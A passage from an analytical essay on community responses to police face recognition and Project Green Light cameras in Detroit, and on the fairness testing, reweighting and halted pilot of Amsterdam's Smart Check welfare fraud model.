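LASER's history supports their doubts only in part. The survey of 300 people added little to the focus groups and was easy for critics to attack. The police department's own documents and database were much more useful, and obtaining them did not require residents to relive anything. The coalition itself doesn't rule out using data. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Organizing against and exposing LAPD's use of data to criminalize communities*, which introduces a later zine about data reforms, says, "It's not that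 we think data can never be useful".

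## Face recognition and police cameras in Detroit

Organizers in Detroit began with the city's public data. In 2015 the city opened the Open Data Portal, a website where anyone can download records of emergency calls, crimes, demolitions and property ownership. The Detroit Digital Justice Coalition, an alliance of local groups, asked residents how each dataset might help or harm them. Meanwhile, police were connecting hundreds of private cameras to a control room downtown, and in 2017 they bought face recognition software.

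### What residents saw in the city's data

The coalition worked with the Detroit Community Technology Project. Residents went through the datasets one at a time, listing their questions about each, then its likely benefits, then its harms.

They thought that records of 911 calls could help the city position its emergency vehicles and help hospitals notice patients who call repeatedly and adjust their care. But they also expected the records to give some neighborhoods a bad reputation and bring in more police, which would lead to more profiling and arrests. They also asked about hang-ups, which seemed to make up most of the calls. Suppose a block produces 100 calls in a month and 70 are hang-ups. A map of calls would show 100, and an insurer looking at it probably wouldn't ask how many involved an emergency. The map involves no model, so a fairness metric would have nothing to compare.

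The residents' notes on other datasets, which the Detroit Digital Justice Coalition published, are just as specific. Demolition records list the contractors, so residents can check whether the money stays in Detroit. The records also give neighbors time to organize to save a building. But they don't show which buildings matter to people, and residents saw no clear way to dispute an entry. The city's app for reporting problems can get a pothole filled, but if a neighbor reports a broken-down car as abandoned, the city may tow it, and the owner then has to pay a fine.

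In a survey by the Detroit Digital Justice Coalition and Detroit Community Technology Project, respondents wanted the city to share the locations of working streetlights and the number of police brutality complaints. They didn't want anyone to collect records of what people buy with food assistance. Half said a government agency had asked them for personal data they were uncomfortable sharing. The respondents were an unusual group, because almost 80% had heard of the city's open data portal, and about half of those had first heard of it from the coalition, its technology fairs or Allied Media Projects.

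The coalition turned the research into guidelines, which DetroitData lists. Under these, the city should protect the people the data describes, store no personal information about people who use city services, and warn the public before releasing new data. The city was slow to give residents a formal role. It began taking nominations for an advisory committee when the portal opened, but according to the Detroit Digital Justice Coalition's *Research Method*, it had only recently convened the committee when the coalition reviewed the portal.

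### Project Green Light and the case for it

Project Green Light began in January 2016 at eight gas stations. According to *Project Greenlight Detroit*, a Michigan State University evaluation (Circo, Rogers and colleagues, 2020), a participating business installs high-quality cameras and a flashing green light, and sends live video to the police department's Real Time Crime Center. In return, police give top priority to 911 calls from that address and visit regularly. Police started with gas stations because their analysts had found violent crime concentrated on certain streets, particularly those with gas stations, bars and convenience stores.

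Owners pay $4,000 to $6,000 for the cameras, according to the City of Detroit's *Project Green Light FAQ*. Many evidently think this is worthwhile, since more than 700 had joined by late 2020. One gas station owner told Euronews (2019) that people who used to cause trouble there no longer came. Some residents wanted the cameras too. Michigan Enjoyer, an opinion magazine, describes people in the high-crime Regent Park neighborhood marching on a gas station with an application form to pressure its owner to join.

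The city announced that violent crime had fallen 23% at all participating sites, and 48% at the first eight, compared with 2015. That comparison is weak because police chose the first sites for their crime problems. If a gas station normally has five violent incidents a year and happens to have ten in 2015, a return to five would look as if the cameras had halved violent crime there, even if they had no effect.

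*Estimating the Impact of an Integrated CCTV Program on Crime* (Circo and McGarrell, 2021) compared the first 87 Green Light businesses with 201 similar ones over two years. At the Green Light businesses, reports of property crime rose at first, then property and disorder crimes fell faster than at the others. The later Michigan State evaluation found no measurable change in violent crime overall, but carjackings at participating sites fell by 46% from 2017 to 2019, about twice the decline elsewhere. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that rates crime programs, calls Green Light ineffective at reducing reported disorder and violent crime.

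The cameras have a better record in solving crimes. Police made an arrest in 38% of carjackings at Green Light sites and 19% elsewhere, and the evaluation also found a smaller improvement for robberies. Too few cases had reached a verdict to draw a firm conclusion about convictions. Still, the higher arrest rates are the strongest part of the police's argument for the cameras. This benefit doesn't depend on face recognition, because a detective can recognize a car or a jacket by watching the video.

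### How police added face recognition

Detroit police bought their face recognition software from DataWorks Plus for $1 million. An officer submits a still image of an unknown person, and the software searches a database of photographs for similar faces. According to Data for Black Lives, a national movement of activists and mathematicians with a Detroit branch, residents learned only in 2019 that police had been using the software since 2017.

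They learned about it partly from Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology's *America Under Watch*, which revealed that the contract covered face recognition on live video. City officials called the report "completely false and misleading" and said they didn't use the software that way, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit officials deny police use real-time facial recognition with city surveillance network*. The two accounts are compatible, since a department can pay for a feature and leave it switched off.

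According to Georgetown researchers quoted in Security Today (2019), nothing the city gave to prospective business partners mentioned face recognition. One partner was Summit Medical Center, a women's health clinic. A patient entering the clinic appears on video that police can search by face, though she may have told no one about the visit. This harm comes from collecting the video, and it would be worse if the software recognized her correctly.

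Residents objected at a June 2019 meeting of the Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian body that oversees the department. Tawana Petty, who had coordinated the Our Data Bodies interviews in Detroit, was among them. Later that year the board approved the department's first policy on the software, which police had by then used for nearly two years without one. The policy limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions, prohibited using the software on live video and at protests, and required regular reports to the board. Under the policy, a match was only a lead and could never be the sole basis for an arrest.

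### Accuracy by race and sex

The Georgetown lawyers also encouraged the organizers to read *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong about at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. The study made such accuracy gaps widely known, but it didn't measure how often police software picks the wrong suspect, which is a different task.

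The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests face recognition, came closer to answering that question in 2019, when it measured how often software mistakes photographs of two different people for the same person. For many algorithms, this false positive rate was 10 to 100 times as high for some groups as for others. In American mug shots, it was highest for Native Americans, and higher for Black and Asian people than for white people. However, some algorithms that search large databases showed no detectable gap. NIST has continued to test newer products and publish results by group, so police departments can consider these results when choosing software.

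These tests rely mostly on posed photographs, while a gas station camera may film a man in a cap from above. The police department's records don't show how well the software works on such images. In 2020, 60% of its 115 searches produced a possible match, but the department told BridgeDetroit that it has no figures on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction. Without knowing which matches were right, nobody can calculate a false discovery rate for Detroit or compare the rates for Black and white suspects.

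### Three wrongful arrests and the rules that followed

In 2018 someone stole from Shinola, a store in downtown Detroit. Police used face recognition on an image from the store's cameras, and the results included a photograph of Robert Williams. They put the photograph in a set of six and asked a Shinola employee to pick out the man in the video. The employee, who hadn't been there during the theft, chose Williams. Police arrested Williams in January 2020, but he was not the thief.

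The rule that a match is only a lead does little to prevent this, because detectives can also cite a witness, whose choice isn't independent of the software. The software searches a large database for faces like the thief's, so the man it finds will probably look more like the thief than the other five in the lineup do, whether or not he is guilty. A better algorithm could make this worse when the real thief isn't in the database, by finding a closer lookalike.

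Detroit police also wrongly arrested Michael Oliver in 2019 and Porcha Woodruff in February 2023, each after a face recognition search. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams, says both differed visibly from the suspects. Oliver had tattoos covering his arms, and Woodruff was eight months pregnant. Police arrested her more than three years after the board approved its first policy.

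Williams settled his lawsuit in 2024. Under the settlement, police may not arrest someone based solely on face recognition results. If the software matches someone, police also need independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime before putting them in a lineup. The department added these rules to its policy in August 2024. The lineup rule addresses what went wrong in Williams's case, and it protects people of every race however accurate the software is.

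BridgeDetroit reported in April 2026 that police had made 28 face recognition searches in 2024 and nine in 2025, a 91% drop from 2023. All nine were for Black males, and one produced a lead. The department attributes the decline to the new rules. That is plausible, but the annual totals don't show how much of the 2024 drop came before August.

The settlement also required an audit of every case since 2017 in which police had used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. The department says the audit is complete, but it couldn't immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary. Until the findings are public, there may be more cases than the three already known.

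### What equal accuracy would leave in place

Many organizers would object to face recognition even if it never made a mistake. Data for Black Lives argues that police shouldn't have it at all. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025), written for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, calls it too dangerous "whether it is fully accurate or not". According to the Georgetown report, Black Americans are more likely to be in face databases and to be the people police search for.

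Making face recognition equally accurate across races could reduce the disparity in false matches without eliminating it. Suppose police in a hypothetical city run 90 searches a year for Black suspects and 10 for white suspects, and the software only confuses people of the same race. Each Black man whose photograph is in the database then faces 90 comparisons a year that could produce a false match, and each white man faces 10. If the software is also ten times as likely to make a mistake when comparing two Black faces as when comparing two white faces, a Black man's risk is 90 times a white man's. Equalizing the error rates would reduce that to nine times, and the remaining difference would come from police searching for Black suspects more often.

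In 2020, all but four of the unidentified people in the searches were Black, a larger share than in the city's population, which is about three-quarters Black. Police could reasonably answer that the searches reflect the crimes they investigate, and that most suspects and victims in Detroit will be Black whatever method they use. Testing whether the searches fairly reflect the crimes caught on video would require examining the cases in which police had a usable image and chose not to search.

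A comparison within Detroit also leaves out the suburbs. If a mostly white suburb next door had no camera network connected to its police, a Black Detroiter buying gas would be on police video and a white driver buying gas in the suburb would not. This would be true even if Detroit's software treated every race identically.

| Problem | Would equal and very high accuracy fix it? |
|---|---|
| The software suggests an innocent person | Mostly |
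| A witness picks a lookalike the software has found | Partly, because the real suspect may not be in the database |
| Police search mainly for Black suspects | No |
| Video shows who visits a clinic | No, and identification becomes easier |
| Businesses and customers don't know about the software | No |

Improving accuracy can also require more data. The Detroit Metro Area Communities Study's *DMACS Wave 22 Toplines* (2025) reports the results of a University of Michigan survey of 2,158 residents. Sixty-four percent said they probably or definitely would not let the city use their personal data from government records to make an AI system more accurate, and 22% said they would.

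### "Better than nothing"

*Perceptions of Policing Surveillance Technologies in Detroit* (Lu, Moy and colleagues, 2024) examines what residents thought of the cameras. It uses a survey that 2,339 Detroiters completed in the summer of 2022, and analyzes responses from the 1,908 who gave their race, age, income and gender and identified as men or women. About 91% had heard of Project Green Light, and 64% knew that police used face recognition.

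| Question | Scale | Black respondents | Other respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort with face recognition in police investigations | 1 to 4 | 2.49 | 2.54 |
| Feeling of safety at a business with Green Light | 1 to 3 | 2.51 | 2.43 |
| Effect of more Green Light cameras in the neighborhood | 1 to 3 | 2.56 | 2.44 |

The differences on the two camera questions are small but statistically significant, while the difference on face recognition is not statistically significant. On the three-point scale, 1 means less safe, 2 means no effect and 3 means safer, so the average minus 2 equals the share who would feel safer minus the share who would feel less safe. The averages and standard deviations imply that about 59% of Black respondents who gave an answer would feel safer with more cameras and about 3% would feel less safe, compared with about 50% and 6% of other respondents.

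These figures may be a little high because women made up 71.5% of the people analyzed, and Black women were slightly more positive about the cameras than Black men. But Black men also averaged 2.50 on the question about more cameras. Black women aged 60 and over were the most positive, at 2.67, while Black women under 40 were the most comfortable with face recognition. The article contradicts this last finding in one sentence, but its table and statistical test both support it.

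Lu and colleagues had also worked with two community organizations on the city's Eastside since the fall of 2021. They held focus groups, interviews and educational workshops with 22 residents. All were Black, 19 were women, and their average age was 61. Most had household incomes below $30,000. In these respects they resembled the survey respondents who felt safest with cameras.

These residents saw limits to what the cameras could do. One said that a camera wouldn't save someone from a person with a gun, though it might help catch that person later. A woman in public housing doubted that face recognition could keep up with how often she and her neighbors changed their hair. Another resident, in their late 60s, wouldn't trust the software now but expected the problems to be gone by the time a grandson was 20. Others saw the cameras as a sign that the city was finally spending money on their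 neighborhood, and one of them said, "I'd rather have them than not have them."

The researchers summarize this attitude as "better than nothing." They argue that the survey should not count as evidence of public support, because residents are accepting a flawed system after waiting a long time for anything better. They fear that officials will use the positive answers to justify buying more surveillance. They compare this with the 1994 federal crime bill, whose backers cited Black support for policing but left out the reasons for it.

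A skeptic could reply that the researchers are overriding what people told them. Someone who would rather have cameras than not has stated a preference, and most people support most public services just as halfheartedly. Lu and colleagues say openly that they want to disrupt police surveillance and that the first author has worked with local abolitionist groups. If the survey had found that Black residents felt less safe around cameras, it is hard to imagine the researchers warning readers not to take that as opposition. The workshops may also have influenced some of the 22 residents, who can't represent the 1,908 anyway.

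The researchers are right on the narrower point that asking people whether they would *feel* safer, as the interviewers did, is different from asking whether the city should pay for cameras or connect them to face recognition. The interviewers also offered no alternative to cameras. One Eastside resident, the president of her block club, said she wanted a dog park, a basketball court and a community garden. She might choose cameras over nothing but still prefer a garden, and the survey would record only the first preference.

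The survey is good evidence that most Black Detroiters would feel safer with more cameras if nothing else changed, and the interviews don't contradict it. The interviews suggest that this support is conditional and that many people would give up the cameras in return for something else, but nobody has offered a representative sample that choice. The residents interviewed doubted that cameras prevent violence but hoped the video would help solve crimes, and the Michigan State researchers' evaluations of Green Light roughly support both views.

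### Do the organizers speak for Detroit?

In June 2020 a caravan of 40 vehicles drove past the homes of three council members to protest Green Light and a $219,000 extension of the face recognition contract, according to Biometric Update's *DataWorks face biometrics police contract extension on hold as Detroit residents protest*. The marchers in Regent Park had wanted the opposite. Both groups were small and self-selected, so neither can show what a typical resident thinks. The council approved the contract that September.

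The organizers then tried to add a ban on face recognition to the city's charter, as part of a Detroiters' Bill of Rights that also covered water, housing and transit. They met several times a week for nearly a year, and many of their proposals went into a revised charter. Voters rejected it by about two to one in August 2021. The charter contained dozens of other changes and the mayor had warned about its cost, so the vote wasn't a referendum on face recognition, but it also doesn't support the claim that a majority backed the organizers.

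Surveys show where organizers and other residents disagree, and by how much. In the Detroit Metro Area Communities Study's *Detroiters' Views on Crime and Policing* (2021), 42% of residents said that more police in their neighborhood would make them feel safer, and 10% said less safe. "Less safe" was a more common answer among white residents than Black residents (14% against 8%), people with a college degree (16% against 8%), and people who had lived in Detroit for five years or less (24% against 8%).

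People who wanted more police weren't necessarily satisfied with the police they had. In the same survey, 66% thought police killings of Black people were part of a broader pattern of mistreatment, and most wanted stronger civilian oversight. Suffolk University's *Detroit Residents More Concerned About Education and Public Safety Than Police Reform* (2021) reports that 81% of Black residents said police treated them worse because of their race, while 5% said police treated them better.

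Opinion on face recognition is much more evenly divided. In the 2025 survey, 38% supported the city using AI, such as face recognition on video, to identify crime suspects, and 39% opposed it. Fifty-five percent agreed that it could harm some residents even if it helped others. Interviewers asked a different random group about using the same technology to find missing children, and 57% supported it and 15% opposed it. Because the groups were random, the purpose probably explains most of the difference. A fairness metric would give the same result for the same software in both uses.

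The organizers are therefore a small minority on cameras and patrols, but opposition to face recognition is about as common as support. Their standing also comes from having forced the department to report its searches and helped win the limits of 2019. Even if nine in ten residents felt safer with face recognition, Williams would still have a right not to be jailed for looking like someone else. A majority has a much stronger claim to decide whether the city keeps its cameras than whether police may arrest someone on such weak evidence.

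### Detroit in 2026

Detroit police have almost stopped using face recognition, but the city has not banned it. The department says it has spent nothing on the software since 2022. It can still ask the Michigan State Police to run a search, and says it includes those searches in its reports. Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer, welcomed the decline but told BridgeDetroit that the number of searches should be zero. The department still says the software is useful for identifying suspects.

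The cameras have lasted better, and Project Green Light now has more than 1,000 partners, according to Michigan Enjoyer. In October, CBS News' *Questions remain over the future of Flock camera use in Detroit* reported on a newer dispute over cameras that read license plates. Michigan lawmakers from both parties have introduced a bill, supported by the ACLU, to limit how police use and share license plate data, according to CBS News' *Use of license plate readers in Metro Detroit under scrutiny*.

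Mary Sheffield, who worked with the organizers on the Bill of Rights when she was a council member, is now mayor. In March 2026 she ordered thousands of new streetlights for residential blocks, which residents had wanted for years, according to the City of Detroit's *Mayor Sheffield, Public Lighting Authority announce plan to restore Mid-Block Lighting* (2026). Installation was due to begin in the summer. Streetlights collect no data, so they are close to the alternative that the 2022 survey didn't offer. If people want cameras mainly because they are better than nothing, support for them should drop on the first blocks to get lights. The University of Michigan could test this by repeating its earlier question about cameras.

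## Welfare fraud scoring in Amsterdam

In 2019, Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. The department tested the model for bias before it affected anyone, and asked a council of benefit recipients and their advocates for advice. The participants told the city to stop, but it went ahead with a pilot.

Dutch officials had the recent child care benefits scandal in mind. The national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles for the benefits, and over six years it wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The scandal drove families into debt and led the government to resign in 2021, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes a joint investigation by MIT Technology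 Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

Amsterdam was unusual in testing its welfare fraud model for bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that Rotterdam had never run code to check whether its fraud model singled out vulnerable groups. France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias either.

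### How Smart Check scored an application

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over this first screening, so that investigators would receive fewer applications and find real problems in a larger share of them. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

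According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's Algorithm Register entry on the model, it used the population register and the welfare department's files. It reduced these records to 15 features, such as the applicant's total assets, the number of addresses on file, and any earlier claims. The final version left out gender, nationality and age. It also left out postal codes, which can stand in for ethnicity.

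Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine. In its basic form, this kind of model learns a separate curve for each feature. To score an applicant, it takes one number from each curve and adds them to a starting value. Suppose the starting value is −0.20, an applicant's four addresses add 0.50, her assets subtract 0.10 and an earlier claim adds 0.15. The total is 0.35, which a standard formula converts to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Smart Check labeled any application above 0.56 "investigation-worthy", so it would flag this one. An official could see that the addresses made the difference, because without them the score would have been 0.46.

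The designers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to identify features that tended to accompany a real problem. The labels on those investigations were investigators' judgments, and the city admitted they were open to interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, a University of Amsterdam researcher whom the city consulted, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes with one ethnic group, the model could learn to associate that group with more fraud. The past investigations were also a poor sample of welfare applicants, since more than half carried the label "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

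A flag led to a review by employees, not an automatic decision on the application. Çapkurt (2025) describes the steps in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*. An employee first went through a checklist of six questions, including whether the three most important data points clearly indicated an unlawful claim. If the employee still had doubts, an enforcement specialist investigated and advised a third employee, who made the decision.

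Applicants had reason to fear an investigation. Investigators can demand bank records, summon people to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, and payments may be delayed in the meantime. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city and a former fraud investigator, told the reporters that more than half of the investigations of applications find no wrongdoing, and that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

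Çapkurt could not establish whether applicants ever learned why the model had flagged them. The city had chosen an explainable model, but perhaps only city staff saw the explanations.

### Four measures of the first model

The city gave Lighthouse Reports the model's confusion matrices for several groups. The first version of Smart Check produced these figures for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

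| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch applicants |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch applicants |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch applicants |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch applicants |

The model was 1.7 times as likely to flag a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong in their application as a Dutch one. But among flagged applicants, the Dutch were more likely to have done nothing wrong. Dutch applicants could therefore complain that the city was willing to investigate them on weaker grounds, and both groups' complaints about the model would be correct.

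The four percentages are enough to reconstruct each group's matrix. Scaled to 1,000 applicants per group, it looks like this.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 354 | 209 |
| False positives | 177 | 137 |
| False negatives | 243 | 261 |
| True negatives | 226 | 393 |
| Base rate | 60% | 47% |

These base rates are far too high for welfare applicants in general. They resemble the rate in the training data, where investigators had already picked out the suspicious cases. The gap between 60% and 47% might exist because one group's applications contained errors more often, or because investigators looked harder at foreigners. The matrix doesn't provide enough information to distinguish these explanations.

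### Why the measures conflict

The disagreement between the measures follows from the base rates. Take a group of N applicants with base rate p, and let TPR be the true positive rate, the share of true cases that the model catches. The group contains pN true cases, so the model catches TPR × pN of them. For every correct flag there are FDR/(1−FDR) wrong ones, where FDR is the false discovery rate. (Among non-Dutch applicants, one flag in three was wrong, which makes half a wrong flag for every correct one.) The number of false positives is therefore pN × TPR × FDR/(1−FDR). Dividing by the (1−p)N people who should not be flagged gives the false positive rate, FPR:

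FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [FDR/(1−FDR)] × TPR

This is about 44% for the non-Dutch group (1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59) and about 26% for the Dutch group (0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44).

Suppose the city requires the model to have a false discovery rate of one in three and to catch 60% of the true cases in both groups. The last two terms of the formula are then the same for both groups, but the first still differs, so the false positive rate has to be 44% for non-Dutch applicants and 27% for Dutch ones. The city could equalize these rates only by letting the false discovery rate or the share of cases caught differ between the groups.

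A model therefore cannot equalize all of these rates when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, except in cases of little practical use, such as a model that never flags anyone wrongly. In 2017, Chouldechova used the same relation to show why the two sides of the COMPAS dispute could not both be satisfied.

The formula doesn't imply Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that reducing bias on one measure will "always" increase it on another. The first model's figures provide a counterexample if we suppose that the city had discarded a random quarter of the flags on non-Dutch applicants.

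| Measure | Non-Dutch before | Non-Dutch after | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.04% | 39.78% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.26% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 32.91% | 25.86% |
| True cases caught | 59% | 44% | 44% |

Four gaps shrink or close. The gap in the false discovery rate doesn't change, because a random draw removes right and wrong flags in the same proportion. The city would have missed more applications with real errors, and treating people differently by nationality might well have been illegal, so this example is not a recommendation. But it shows that a model can become fairer on several measures at once, even though it can't become perfectly fair on all of them. This matters because officials who believe that every improvement creates an equal problem elsewhere have little reason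 to try to make a model fairer.

### The city's choice of metric and the reweighting

Amsterdam chose to equalize the false positive share across groups. Officials based this choice on how a needless investigation affects a person, and they wanted to spread that burden evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it mainly measured how efficiently the model predicts.

The false positive share divides by everyone in the group, including people whose applications contain errors. Suppose the city had met its goal and wrongly flagged 15% of each group. With the base rates above, only 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing wrong with their applications, so 37.5% of those people would be flagged needlessly. The figure for Dutch applicants with nothing wrong would be 28%. A model could therefore pass the city's test and still wrongly flag a larger share of the non-Dutch applicants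 whose applications were correct.

The city tested the first version on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff then reinvestigated the people it flagged, with no consequences for those people. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

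The data scientists responded by reweighting the training data, which means counting some past cases more heavily than others. Suppose that 40 of 100 past cases involved people with a non-Western nationality, and that investigators found a problem in 30 of those 40 and in 30 of the 60 Western cases. The overall rate is 60%, so if nationality made no difference, 24 of the non-Western cases would have a problem. In the standard form of the technique, each of the 30 non-Western cases with a problem therefore counts as 0.8 of a case, and each of the 10 without one counts as 1.6. Western cases count as 1.2 if they had a problem and 0.8 if they didn't. Both groups then have a weighted problem rate of 60%, and a model trained on the weighted cases is less likely to treat features common among migrants as warning signs.

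Reweighting is a good remedy if the original difference came from prejudiced investigators, but if the difference was real, reweighting trains the model not to reflect it. The city couldn't be sure which was true, and it used reweighting because its fairness target required it.

After the reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, but the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. Full-time parents had already been more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants, and their disadvantage also grew. The city had not tried to correct for parenthood, and a spokesperson later said its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children.

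Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom who advised the city informally, had expected something like this. He wrote to officials that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, and that even if the city fixed that, the model might still be unfair to migrant women in certain neighborhoods. He thought the city had used every tool that responsible AI experts recommend on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea".

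### The pilot

In internal tests, the reweighted model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city decided to try it on live applications, where an investigation had real consequences for the applicant. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June through August 2023, while the city's own accounts put the start in April.

According to Çapkurt, the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 (26%). The application form included a notice about the model and an option to opt out. Nobody opted out, but this is weak evidence of consent because the applicants needed the money.

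The city had wanted fewer investigations, but the number rose. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low, which is likely because more than half of the cases used to train the model had a problem. The threshold would have been easy to raise, but the bias was harder to explain because it had changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

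Some of this reversal may have been due to chance. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% gap would mean that roughly 112 women and 92 men were wrongly flagged. An unbiased model would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. The actual numbers may differ, but a pilot of this size could detect only a large difference between groups.

That may be why accounts of the result differ. Lighthouse Reports describes a model that had become biased against the opposite groups. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, calls the bias analysis inconclusive in *Slimme Check* (2024), which uses the project's Dutch name.

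The accounts also disagree about how well the model picked out applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports found that it was barely more likely than caseworkers to do so, but according to the city's evaluation, it was more effective than the manual process. Lighthouse Reports adds that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there were no caseworker results from the same period to compare it with.

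Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He had made it a condition that the model not discriminate, and the city could not rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt objects that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, and that the city should have asked how much bias is acceptable and how to reduce the worst kinds. She is vice-chair of the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission, one of the bodies that had approved the project, but her point is sound, since no model or caseworker could meet the alderman's condition if it were strictly applied.

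Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months to refine the model. The elected city council agreed with the alderman the following April.

### The Participation Council's objections

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, had reached its own conclusion 20 months before the alderman did. City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in the fall of 2021. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a member who had helped found an organization for women on welfare in the 1970s. She and her colleagues wanted to know whether the model would help or hurt them, and two more meetings did not reassure them.

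In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the experiment. It wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that using so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of welfare applications were fraudulent. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, members objected to the lack of democratic control and to the use of year of birth as a risk factor, which they considered discriminatory.

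The pilot's figures illustrate what "disproportionate" means. If 3% of the 1,582 applications were fraudulent, that would be about 47. Even if Smart Check had caught them all, some 360 of the 408 people it flagged, nearly nine in ten, would not have been committing fraud. The city could answer that it was looking for any serious error, including honest mistakes that later leave people owing money. It could also dispute the 3%, because Dutch social security law counts every failure to report required information as fraud, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, a draft letter to the city council.

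A fairness metric still cannot assess the council's objection, because proportionality compares the burden on all applicants with what the city gains. The council would have had the same complaint even if Smart Check had distributed its 408 flags evenly.

Van der Vliet and other advocates also thought the city was working on the wrong problem. They worried more that benefits lag behind the cost of living, that recipients must document every change in their lives, and that officials treat them with distrust. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, discussed with a colleague whether the money could have paid for staff to make personal contact with people.

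In response to the Participation Council, the developers cut the number of variables and removed age, along with others that could introduce bias. These changes probably improved the model, but the council had asked the city to abandon it. The council stopped taking part after six months. Its role was consultation on Arnstein's ladder of participation, since the city chose the subject and kept the power to decide.

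De Koning doubts that any design would have won the council over. He told reporters that there was "too much emotion in that group" and that members feared another scandal. He may be right that they would never have agreed, but an advisory council has to be able to reject a proposal. Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association, a union, described a more ordinary fear, that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls" and mistakes would become harder to correct.

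Openresearch.amsterdam concludes that participation played a crucial role and that the concerns of the elected council, which ended the project, reflected those of the Participation Council. But the order of events suggests that the city stopped because of a fairness metric, not because of objections from people on welfare. The city heard the objection about rights and proportionality in March 2022, ran the pilot anyway, and stopped when its own bias test came out badly. If the pilot had passed, the city would probably have kept the model. The city discontinued the Participation Council in 2024.

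Elected politicians also had little say at first. IJmker and her colleagues heard about Smart Check in March 2023, when it had already been in development for years, and she felt that the council was "being informed" rather than asked.

### Going back to the caseworkers

While testing the model, the city had also found that its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. When Groot Wassink ended the pilot, the work went back to the caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, finds this hard to accept. "It is a decision to go back to the analog process," he said, and that process has biases too.

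Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than human agents. The city had spent years trying to correct the model's bias but made no systematic attempt to correct its caseworkers' bias. In the first test, though, the caseworkers were less biased overall than the unweighted model.

The draft letter to the city council says Amsterdam addresses bias among its staff by having a second person check every decision on an application and by offering employees a course on working without prejudice. The drafters also left a note about possibly referring to the Smart Check analysis. The letter reports 301 complaints about how staff treated people from 2021 to 2023. Since 2020, only four complaints had the word "discrimination" in their subject description.

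Complaints are a poor way to find this kind of bias, because a woman who gets a needless home visit can't know that men get fewer. The city found the bias only because it wanted a benchmark for its model. It has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

A more recent dispute concerns fraud investigators at UWV, the national agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits. In October 2026 the newspaper AD described an internal study of the agency's files. Joop's *Grove discriminatie bij UWV, cliënten vaker en zwaarder gestraft* reports that in the district that includes Amsterdam, people with non-Dutch surnames accounted for 44% of the files and 74% of the fines. Per file, they received about 3.6 times as many fines as everyone else. UWV apologized to anyone who felt discriminated against, but said that the data and method were not suitable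 for drawing conclusions, according to Dagblad010's *Vijlbrief* (2026). The agency has a point, because the figures don't show how many of the fines were deserved, but they do make it hard to assume that removing the software protects people from bias.

Opponents of Smart Check also acknowledged bias among caseworkers. When asked about it, van der Vliet replied that her group had always said it existed. But human bias does not show that the city should have continued with the model, because the city had other options. It could have used what it had learned to retrain caseworkers, checked a random sample of applications so that everyone faced the same odds, or investigated fewer people. Unlike a team of caseworkers, a model applies the same pattern to every applicant. A mistake in it therefore reaches everyone, but the city can find and correct that mistake in one place.

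### Sensitive data and fairness tests

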